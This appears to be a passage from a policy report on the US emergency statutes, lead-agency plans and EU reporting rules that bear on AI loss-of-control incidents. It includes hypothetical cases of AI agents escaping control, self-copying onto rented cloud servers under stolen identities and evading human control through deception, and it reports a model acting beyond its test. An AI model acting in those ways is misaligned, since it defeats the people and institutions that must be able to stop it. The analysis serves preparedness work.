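| Defense Production Act | A need to promote national defence | Nobody has to | Priority orders, allocation and demands for information | US companies and individuals | Most powers expire on 11 December 2026 |
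| Communications Act, section 706(d) | A state or threat of war | The president | Closing or controlling wire communication facilities | Their owners | The government must pay compensation |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A threat to the electricity grid | The president | Emergency measures on the grid | Grid operators and users | Orders last 15 days, unless renewed |

### Disaster relief under the Stafford Act

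The Stafford Act, the main law on federal disaster relief, defines a "major disaster" narrowly, as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. The definition could cover the flooding of a town after an AI agent opened a dam's gates, but it would not cover an agent freezing a payment system.

The definition of an "emergency" is much broader. It covers any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health and safety, or avert a catastrophe. Almost any serious loss-of-control incident could meet it.

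A governor normally has to request either declaration. The president can declare an emergency without a request if the problem is mainly a federal responsibility, as President Trump did for COVID-19 in March 2020. An emergency declaration lets the president direct federal agencies to use their existing powers and resources to help, but it doesn't give them new powers over companies. The law limits spending to $5 million per emergency unless the president finds that more help is immediately necessary.

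The Stafford Act is therefore useful for consequence management but not for containment. After a blackout caused by an AI agent, the government could use the act to send generators to hospitals, but not to order the developer to switch the agent off.

### National emergencies and foreign transactions

The National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency and creates no powers of its own. The president declares one, names the statutes he intends to use and informs Congress. Each emergency lasts a year, but the president can keep renewing it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

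The most important statute that a declaration activates for dealing with companies is IEEPA. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. The president can then investigate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president's orders bind everyone under US jurisdiction, including American companies.

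The requirement for a foreign source excludes many AI incidents. A model that a US company trained, tested and lost control of in California is a domestic threat. Government lawyers might try to avoid this limit by pointing to the developer's foreign investors or customers, because the Treasury reads "interest" in property very broadly. But a foreign interest in the property doesn't make the threat foreign, and the lawyers would have to show both.

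IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban on the video app TikTok, partly because of this exemption. A developer that published its model's weights abroad could argue that the weights are informational materials, but no court has settled whether they are. The exemption would be much less useful to a cloud company, which rents out machines.

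In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before accepting that Congress has delegated a power of vast economic or political importance.

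The ruling left the power to block foreign property intact, but the government now takes a greater risk if it bases a new power on a general word such as "regulate" or "use". A general power to shut down AI models would be a large new power. However, an order covering one model for three days is a much smaller step than tariffs on most of the country's imports, so a court might not apply the doctrine.

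### The Defense Production Act

The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that he can use the act's main powers over contracts whenever he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it could cover a serious AI incident.

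#### Priority orders and allocation

The government can use a priority order to make a company accept a contract and fill it before other customers' orders, though the government still has to pay. During a loss-of-control incident, it could use these orders to get forensic specialists, computing power or replacement equipment quickly. Priority orders make companies do work, so they are a poor way to make a developer stop.

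The same part of the act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation directive can require someone to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. Read literally, that prohibition could cover running an AI model in a data centre.

The best precedent comes from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval, in order to keep scarce supplies for American hospitals. Switching off a dangerous model serves a different purpose, because nobody else needs the servers. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the government would also have to find that the material was scarce, critical and essential to national defence.

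Even if the government can't use the Defense Production Act to stop a model, it can use it to protect companies that help. A company that complies with an order under the act is not liable for damages that result, which could reassure a cloud company that expects a customer to sue. The act also covers voluntary agreements, which let competitors coordinate with some protection from antitrust law. In June 2026 Trump invoked this provision so that arms manufacturers could discuss shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers and cloud companies could make a similar agreement to share account details and shut down copies of a model together. They would need to negotiate it before an incident, because the munitions agreement had been in preparation for about nine months when Trump invoked the provision.

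#### Demands for information

The act also lets the government require reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas when it needs information to administer or enforce it. This is the emergency power most likely to help in the in-house case, because it doesn't depend on an outside victim or a product on the market. The government could ask a developer which models it was running and what had gone wrong, but it could not use this power to order the developer to stop.

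#### Expiry

Congress has to keep renewing most of the act. A stopgap spending law of September 2026 changed the expiry date in the U.S. Code from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The House passed the law 370–48 and the Senate 90–6, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists two lapses of the Defense Production Act in the last 40 years, including one from October to November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place new orders under some existing ones. The protection from damages claims and the provision on voluntary agreements don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

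The DPA Modernization Act, a bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the expiring provisions to 2031. It would also limit the use of priority powers to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act or a public health emergency. An AI incident isn't a natural disaster and would rarely be a public health emergency, so the president would normally have to declare a national emergency first. Declaring one would add little delay for a president who wants to act, but it would make the decision public and give Congress an opportunity to end the emergency. In August the bill had no Senate companion.

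### Powers over communications and electricity

Section 706 of the Communications Act, codified at 47 U.S.C. 606, contains the closest thing to a power to shut down communications. Under subsection (c), the president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. Those conditions are broad, but the power to close radio stations does not cover an AI model in a data centre.

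Subsection (d) lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" or put them under a government department's control, but only during a proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added this power in January 1942, shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The statute's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental" to sending signals by wire or cable, so a government lawyer could argue that a data centre is part of a communication facility. A cloud company would reply that its computers mainly process data rather than transmit it.

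The subsection doesn't expressly require the war to have caused the danger. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, so a president might try to use that war to justify closing a data centre. He would still have to consider the closure necessary for national security and defence, and a judge could reasonably be sceptical if the war were unrelated to the danger.

The government could also try to cut the power. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures after the president declares a grid security emergency. The definition of such an emergency includes a "malicious act" using electronic communication, which raises the same problem as other laws written with human attackers in mind. The orders must also protect or restore the grid's reliability, so they would suit an agent attacking power stations but not one merely consuming their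 electricity.

### How the government has used these powers against AI developers

#### The 2023 reporting requirement

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, certain powerful AI models. Companies had to report on training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

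The order's definition of these models mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception. A report could therefore have warned the government about a model before it caused an incident. But the order gave the government no new power to stop training if a report was alarming.

In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised the rule. No court ruled on whether the act allowed such broad reporting requirements, so a future president could try again but would face the same legal uncertainty.

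#### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute began with a $200 million contract. Anthropic would not let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted permission for every lawful use. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the department had threatened both to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove these restrictions. He said the threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

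The government didn't use the Defense Production Act. The next day Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reported. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a significant supply-chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

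The department had also designated Anthropic under another procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. In August a federal court in California set that designation aside because the law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

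On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the March designation. It ruled that the supply-chain act concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the decision. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says contractors should treat the designation as binding for now.

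The ruling could make it easier to remove a misaligned model from military systems, because the department wouldn't have to show that the developer had bad intentions. But the designation affects only government work, so Anthropic could continue to run Claude and sell it to everyone else.

One part of the court's reasoning could discourage safety measures. The judges counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates to its software as evidence of a supply-chain risk. Responders would want a developer to have that ability, because updates could fix or disable a misbehaving model that a customer was already using.

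Export controls have come closer than any emergency statute to making a developer switch off its models. But the June 2026 directive to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, so it would not have stopped American staff from running the models inside the company.

### Could the government make a cloud company switch off the servers?

Suppose that in the copies case some of the copies run on servers in Virginia. The copies rent these servers from a US cloud company under an American's stolen identity, pay their bills and haven't attacked anyone. Investigators ask the company to close the account, but it refuses because it thinks the customer is genuine and fears a lawsuit. CISA can't order a private company to disconnect its machines, and the FBI may not have enough evidence for a warrant. The president's lawyers would probably work through the options as follows.

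1. They look for a foreign link. If the copies rent the servers through a company registered abroad, the president can use IEEPA to block that company's property and prohibit US firms from serving it. Under an executive order of January 2021, the Commerce Department can also restrict foreign customers' accounts with US cloud companies. Since other copies are running abroad, the government could argue that the threat comes in substantial part from outside the country. An IEEPA order could also cover servers that the US cloud company operates overseas.
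2. If there is no foreign interest in the account or the servers, they turn to the Defense Production Act. A priority order could reserve computing power for the government, but the cloud company might supply it from spare machines and leave the copies running. An allocation directive prohibiting the company from using the specific servers would be more precise, provided the act hasn't expired.
3. If the directive looks too weak, they consider section 706 of the Communications Act. This requires a proclaimed state or threat of war, and they must also persuade a court that the data centre is a wire communication facility.
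4. If no statute fits, the president can claim authority directly under the Constitution, to protect the country from an urgent threat. This is the weakest option.

Government lawyers would probably choose IEEPA if they found a foreign link and an allocation directive under the Defense Production Act if they did not. The company might comply with a directive at once, since the Act would protect it from a damages claim. If it refused, the government could ask a court to enforce the directive. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which is a modest threat to a large cloud company but a more serious one to its executives.

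#### How a court would review the order

The leading case on presidential power in an emergency is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president had no power to do this.

Courts now mainly use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion to judge whether a president has the power to act. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. When Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances.

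A president who issued an IEEPA order against a foreign customer would be acting with Congress's approval, and the government would probably win in court. An allocation directive would be harder to defend. The government would cite the breadth of the allocation power, the Commerce Department's regulations and the inclusion of critical infrastructure in the definition of national defence. The cloud company would argue that Congress meant the act to direct scarce resources to those who needed them for defence, and that the government was using it to ban a customer. After the tariff ruling, the company's argument seems somewhat stronger, unless the government also needed the servers.

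If the court rejected the directive, the history of the Defense Production Act would weaken the government's claim to constitutional authority. The original act included a power to requisition property. Truman did not rely on it when he seized the steel mills, and the government admitted that he hadn't met its conditions. Congress let the power expire in 1953, a year after *Youngstown*. The cloud company could argue that Congress had deliberately taken away the power the president now claimed. The government could answer that nobody in 1953 was thinking about AI models renting computers, so a court can infer little from Congress's silence.

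In practice, the order might achieve its purpose before the courts had finished reviewing it. Truman seized the mills on 8 April 1952. A district judge ruled against him on 29 April, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold, and the Supreme Court didn't decide the case until 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. A cloud company can switch off servers in minutes. If it complied and sued later, the copies would stay off until somebody restarted the servers, even if the company won.

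The uncertainty matters most if the company refuses to comply. The government would then need a judge to act quickly on an untested interpretation of a 1950 law, and copies of the model might move to other servers in the meantime.

### The case for a new emergency power

A clear statute would remove much of that delay. Congress could specify what evidence the government needs, which official may issue an order and how soon a judge must review it. Without such a statute, a president facing a dangerous model is likely to stretch an existing law, and the courts would have to decide its limits during the crisis.

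A declaration under the National Emergencies Act only activates powers that Congress has granted elsewhere. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued in 2023 that the president already has the power to declare a national emergency, take the minimum necessary control of AI companies and put government-appointed, nonvoting directors on their boards. The article also relies on the president's war powers, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Truman in *Youngstown*, even though the country was fighting the Korean War.

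In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model law that included emergency powers over dangerous AI. The White House has since preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord committing to monitor their models and prevent the models from hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called this approach self-policing. The accord doesn't provide for government orders to shut down AI models.

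Opponents of a new general shutdown power have good reason to fear abuse. A court has found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how officials should use AI. With such a power, the administration could have threatened to close the company's whole business, not just exclude it from government contracts.

Emergency powers also tend to grow and to last longer than Congress intended. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by expanding the meaning of national defence. The emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, is still in force. AI would create many opportunities to expand and prolong these powers, because almost every company may soon depend on a model that someone could call dangerous.

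Congress considered a related power in 2010, when a Senate bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on critical infrastructure for up to 30 days at a time, using the least disruptive means feasible. Critics called it an internet "kill switch". Its sponsors revised it in 2011 to state that no official could shut down the internet, but neither version became law. The limits on duration and method were evidently not enough to reassure people about a power that applied so broadly.

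A narrower AI power would be easier to justify. It could apply only to a specific model that the developer or cloud company could not or would not stop, and the order could lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. The law should also prohibit officials from using the power to change what a model says or to remove its restrictions, since the Anthropic dispute was about access rather than an uncontrolled system. An order would still be useless if the developer had no reliable way to switch its model off, and some laws have begun to impose a separate duty to have one.

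Even a narrow power might make developers more reluctant to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of their 2026 incidents voluntarily, and they might have been slower to disclose them if each disclosure could have led to a shutdown. Congress could reduce this problem by barring shutdown orders against any developer that reports promptly and has already contained the model. Developers would then have a reason to report early, when a model is easiest to stop.

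## How the United States names a lead agency, and the missing AI plan

The president holds most federal emergency powers, but somebody else has to run the response. For hazards such as epidemics and radiation leaks, the government has chosen a lead agency in advance. No published federal plan names one for AI. If a loss-of-control incident became an emergency today, a 2003 directive would make the Secretary of Homeland Security the default coordinator, though the White House could choose someone else.

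### How the government assigns a lead

President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 in February 2003. It makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the main federal official for managing incidents inside the country. The Secretary coordinates the federal response to a terrorist attack, major disaster or other emergency if any one of these conditions holds:

- another federal agency, acting under its own authority, asks for the Secretary's help;
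- state and local authorities cannot cope and ask for federal help;
- more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved;
- the president tells the Secretary to take charge.

A serious AI incident could meet the third condition within hours, because the FBI, CISA and CAISI would all have reason to get involved. But the Secretary could only coordinate them. Directive 5 leaves the other agencies' legal powers unchanged and adds no power over private companies. A later order, Presidential Policy Directive 44 of November 2016, covers identifying a lead agency and making sure it can manage an incident.

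The National Response Framework explains how agencies work together once a response begins. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published the current edition in October 2019. The framework covers all hazards and is always in effect. It groups federal help into 15 emergency support functions, each with a coordinating agency. For example, the Department of Energy coordinates work on energy supplies, and the Department of Health and Human Services coordinates medical care. CISA coordinates the function that links the government with businesses and infrastructure owners, which is the closest match for dealing with an AI developer. None of the 15 functions covers stopping an AI system.

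The support functions describe types of help, so they apply whatever caused the damage. The government has also written annexes and operational plans for some hazards, explaining who leads and what is unusual about the danger. These cover biological incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, food and agriculture, oil and chemical spills, and long power cuts. Cyber incidents have their own plan under Directive 41.

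#### Whether these documents are still in force

FEMA has changed considerably since 2019. In January 2025, President Trump set up a council to review the agency. In March, he ordered a review of national preparedness and response policies, aimed at moving away from the all-hazards approach. FEMA lost roughly a tenth of its staff in the first half of that year.

The order to review these policies did not itself repeal them, and the government does not appear to have withdrawn Directive 5, the 2019 framework or the main annexes as of December 2026. Federal law also makes FEMA responsible for maintaining a single national response plan, so some version of the framework should survive. But a move away from all-hazards planning would do the most damage where no specific plan exists, and responders to an AI incident currently have little except the general framework to rely on.

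### Two plans that an AI plan could copy

#### Biological incidents

The Department of Health and Human Services leads the federal public health and medical response to a biological incident, whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Its role is based on the Public Health Service Act and the biological annex. If someone may have released a disease on purpose, the FBI investigates while the department continues to manage the medical response. The department can also help contain an outbreak by quarantining travellers who may be carrying certain diseases.

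An AI plan could also keep the same lead agency whether or not there is a human attacker, so that responders could start work before finding out.

Even a plan backed by a statute doesn't bind the White House, as the COVID-19 response showed. On 29 January 2020 the White House announced a task force under the health secretary, Alex Azar. On 26 February Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response, and in mid-March FEMA took over the coordination of federal operations. The leadership changed twice in about seven weeks, even though officials had planned for a pandemic.

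#### Nuclear and radiological incidents

Under the nuclear and radiological annex, the lead agency for an accident depends mainly on who owns or licenses the material.

| Source of the danger | Lead agency |
|---|---|
| A site or material that the Defense or Energy Department owns or operates | That department |
| A site or material under licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state acting by agreement with it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
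| A spacecraft that NASA or the Defense Department manages | NASA or the Defense Department |
| Material with no known owner or licence | Usually the Environmental Protection Agency, or the Coast Guard in some coastal areas |

This arrangement often puts an agency in charge of material it already knows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, inspects the power stations it licenses and can order an operator to shut down a reactor.

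Part of the scheme would transfer easily to AI, since the Defense Department could lead when a model it runs gets out of control. But private developers don't need a federal licence to train or run a model, so no agency corresponds to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The scheme would therefore leave the most advanced models without a lead agency.

The annex's rule for ownerless material may be even more useful. A lost radioactive source is dangerous even if nobody knows whose it was, so the annex provides a fallback lead agency. An AI plan would also need a fallback lead, for copies of an AI that can't be traced to an owner.

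### Whether any federal plan names AI as a hazard

None of the published annexes treats AI as a hazard in its own right. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, argues more broadly that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and that reporting laws don't fill the gap because "reporting is not response". The group promotes emergency planning for AI, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the list of annexes supports its claim.

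The nearest exception is a risk assessment that RAND produced for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 had required the department to assess threats to civilisation. The assessment covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change, but it did not assign anyone to respond. The same law called for a new annex on catastrophic incidents, to meet civilians' basic needs such as food, water and shelter. The annex would help with consequence management but would not help contain a model.

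### What would happen by default

Without an AI plan, officials would probably look at the damage and use the plan that fits it best.

| Case | Nearest existing plan | Likely lead | What the plan leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape case | Cyber plan | CISA for helping victims, the FBI for the investigation | Who stops the model at its developer |
| Permissions case | Cyber plan for deleted records; possibly none for payments | CISA, or the Treasury if banks are in trouble | Whether anyone treats it as an incident |
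| In-house case | None, unless officials classify it as a cyber incident | The developer | Whether the government even finds out |
| Copies case | Cyber plan for the copying | The Secretary of Homeland Security, or someone the White House picks | Who deals with cloud companies and foreign governments |

Choosing a plan by an incident's effects works well for treating the damage, since a hospital with no electricity needs a generator whatever caused the power cut. This approach works less well for containment, because one AI agent could cause several kinds of damage at once. If it disrupted hospitals and payment systems, the health department, the Treasury, CISA and the FBI might each work on a separate part of the problem. Directive 5 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinate them, but the Secretary might have no one who understood the model.

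The White House could also pick a lead once an incident has begun. The president could then choose someone suited to the incident, and a lead with his backing can settle arguments between agencies quickly. But that person would start without a trained team or an agreed list of contacts. Developers also wouldn't know whom to call, which can waste a lot of time, as it did when OpenAI emailed an unread Australian inbox.

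### What an AI annex would have to state

An AI annex could be short, but it would have to answer five questions.

1. When does it apply? A sensible trigger would be that an agent has reached systems outside its operator's control, or that the operator can't confirm it has stopped the agent. Officials shouldn't have to rule out a human attacker first or wait for a presidential declaration. A near-miss would require only a notice.
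2. Who leads? As in the nuclear annex, this could depend on who runs the model. The Defense Department would lead for its own models and a civilian agency for its own, with support from CISA. The annex would also have to name one agency for private developers' models and a fallback for copies that nobody operates. It would need a rule for handing over the lead, for instance to FEMA once the main task is helping the public.
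3. Who supports the lead? CAISSI could advise on the model's behaviour, CISA could help victims, and the FBI could trace the agent and preserve evidence. The State Department would contact foreign governments if copies were running abroad.
4. Which legal powers can responders use? For each step, from closing a cloud account to shutting down a data centre, the annex should identify the statute and the official who can act under it. An annex can't create new powers, so its authors should also record where none exists.
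5. What must the developer do? It should keep a contact on duty at all times, tell the lead agency which related models are running, and preserve logs and weights. It should also name someone who can order a full shutdown.

The developer's role would be the hardest part to settle. The annex couldn't leave the developer in charge of the response, as Directive 41 largely does, but responders would still have to involve the developer because its engineers know the system best.

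The law on oil spills offers a compromise. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal government directs the clean-up, including the responsible company's work, when a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP supplied engineers and equipment while a Coast Guard admiral, Thad Allen, led the national response. A similar arrangement would let an AI developer's staff do the technical work without leaving the company to decide when the danger was over. But a statute allowed the Coast Guard to direct BP, while under an AI annex the government could only ask a developer to accept direction, unless the developer had agreed to it in a contract.

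### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section on building the federal government's capacity for AI incident response. As quoted by Raunak and Cihon, it called for "prudent planning" so that the failure of an AI system would do as little damage as possible to critical services or infrastructure. It recommended three measures:

- NIST, including CAISI, should work with industry to include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams.
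- CISA's response playbooks should cover AI systems and require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers and CAISI.
- The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

These measures would improve the technical side of a response, but none includes choosing a lead agency or writing an AI annex.

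NIST has made the most visible progress. More than 400 people took part in its May workshop, and NIST presented the October practices on control incidents as a step towards the plan's goal, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover how companies manage their own incidents, not how federal agencies divide the work. Workshop participants warned that AI agent failures might unfold faster than human responders could react, MeriTalk reported. If they are right, the government needs to choose a lead agency before an incident begins.

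### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

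The Force's charter covers incident response more directly than the Action Plan does. The Force is to propose measures to better prepare the government and companies to respond to threats, according to POLITICO's account of the charter, relayed in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. It must also review how AI developers notify the government of breaches and hacks. The charter treats developers as ultimately responsible for the risks of their models. According to Hindustan Times, the Force is also to examine whether the law should require developers to report breaches and hacks, and its final report will cover AI risks, civil liberties and standards for advanced models.

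Kupor raised both notification and contingency plans in a statement on 8 October. The Force has since done much more on notification.

#### What it had done by December

The Force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. By 13 October it was telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not specify a penalty.

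On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started the 120-day deadline for its report. The report should therefore be due around 12 February 2027. The members commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

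They also set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's committee is the obvious place to write an AI annex, but his published task is only to create ways for developers to give the government early warnings.

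By the next reported meeting, on 12 November, the Force had begun to offer companies incentives to report. Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and members discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News reported that an unnamed official had told Bloomberg the Force had urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. These incentives could produce more reports than vague threats did. However, an existing law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information was due to expire in December.

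On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps may prevent some incidents, but in its account of the meeting the White House did not mention who would take charge if one occurred.

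#### A study group or a response body?

The Force is mainly a study and coordination group. Its reported tasks are to review procedures, make recommendations and talk to companies. It shows no sign of running an operations centre or keeping officers on duty, and its charter, as reported, gives it no power to order a shutdown. Clayton has said that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. The Justice Department has since set up its own AI task force to coordinate its cases and serve as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

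The Force's leadership is also unusual for a response body. None of its four leaders runs CISA, the FBI or FEMA, and Clayton's office has only a supporting role under Directive 41.

The Force could still become more permanent, because Wiles can extend its work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to another agency. CAISSI officials have already been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That might help a lead chosen by the White House get technical advice quickly, but it has raised concerns about CAISSI's independence. An expert who reports to a political office may find it harder to say that a favoured company has lost control of its model.

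### Can a task force lead without a statute?

Some members of Congress doubt that the Force can do the job. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, Hindustan Times reported. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. On this view, a group without a statute has no powers of its own and may disappear when the president loses interest, so companies have little reason to treat it as the lead.

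The administration answers that the government can do more with the laws it already has. The Force is to recommend better ways to respond "including under authorities it already has", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). This approach is also faster than passing a new law. The Force held its first official meeting 11 days after Trump announced it, sooner than any AI bill could pass Congress.

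The November elections haven't removed this obstacle. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto, however, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms could attract majorities that large.

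Trahan is pursuing legislation anyway. In November she released an updated version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum standard for AI legislation (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build more powerful successors.

A president can name a lead agency without Congress. Presidents Bush and Obama assigned leading roles through Directives 5 and 41, and Trump could do the same for AI without waiting for the Force's report. Agencies would have to follow his directive, and developers would at least know whom to call. But the critics are right that a future president could withdraw it, and that a developer who refused to stop its model could ignore a coordinator with no legal power to enforce the request.

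## The European Union: incident reports to the AI Office and the crisis mechanisms

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. But other bodies coordinate the EU's response to a crisis. No published rule appears to require the AI Office to pass a report on to them, so officials would have to decide whether and when to do so.

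### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act treats an AI incident or malfunction as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
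- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition doesn't require an attacker or depend on whether the system had authority to act, which avoids the main problem with the US definitions of a cyber incident. But it does require harm, so a developer that catches a misaligned agent early may not have to report it.

There are two reporting routes. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. Shorter limits apply to deaths and disrupted infrastructure.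 The national authority must then notify the Commission immediately.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. That summer, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice the duty to report starts on those dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay, in its introductory text, to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

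Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities as appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. For loss-of-control incidents, it matters more than the reporting duty for high-risk systems, because an agent that writes code or runs experiments would rarely count as high-risk.

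The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 excludes incidents that developers must report under Article 55. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident. They want the guidance to cover harm that arises when several systems interact, which may have no single cause.

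### The Code of Practice's deadlines

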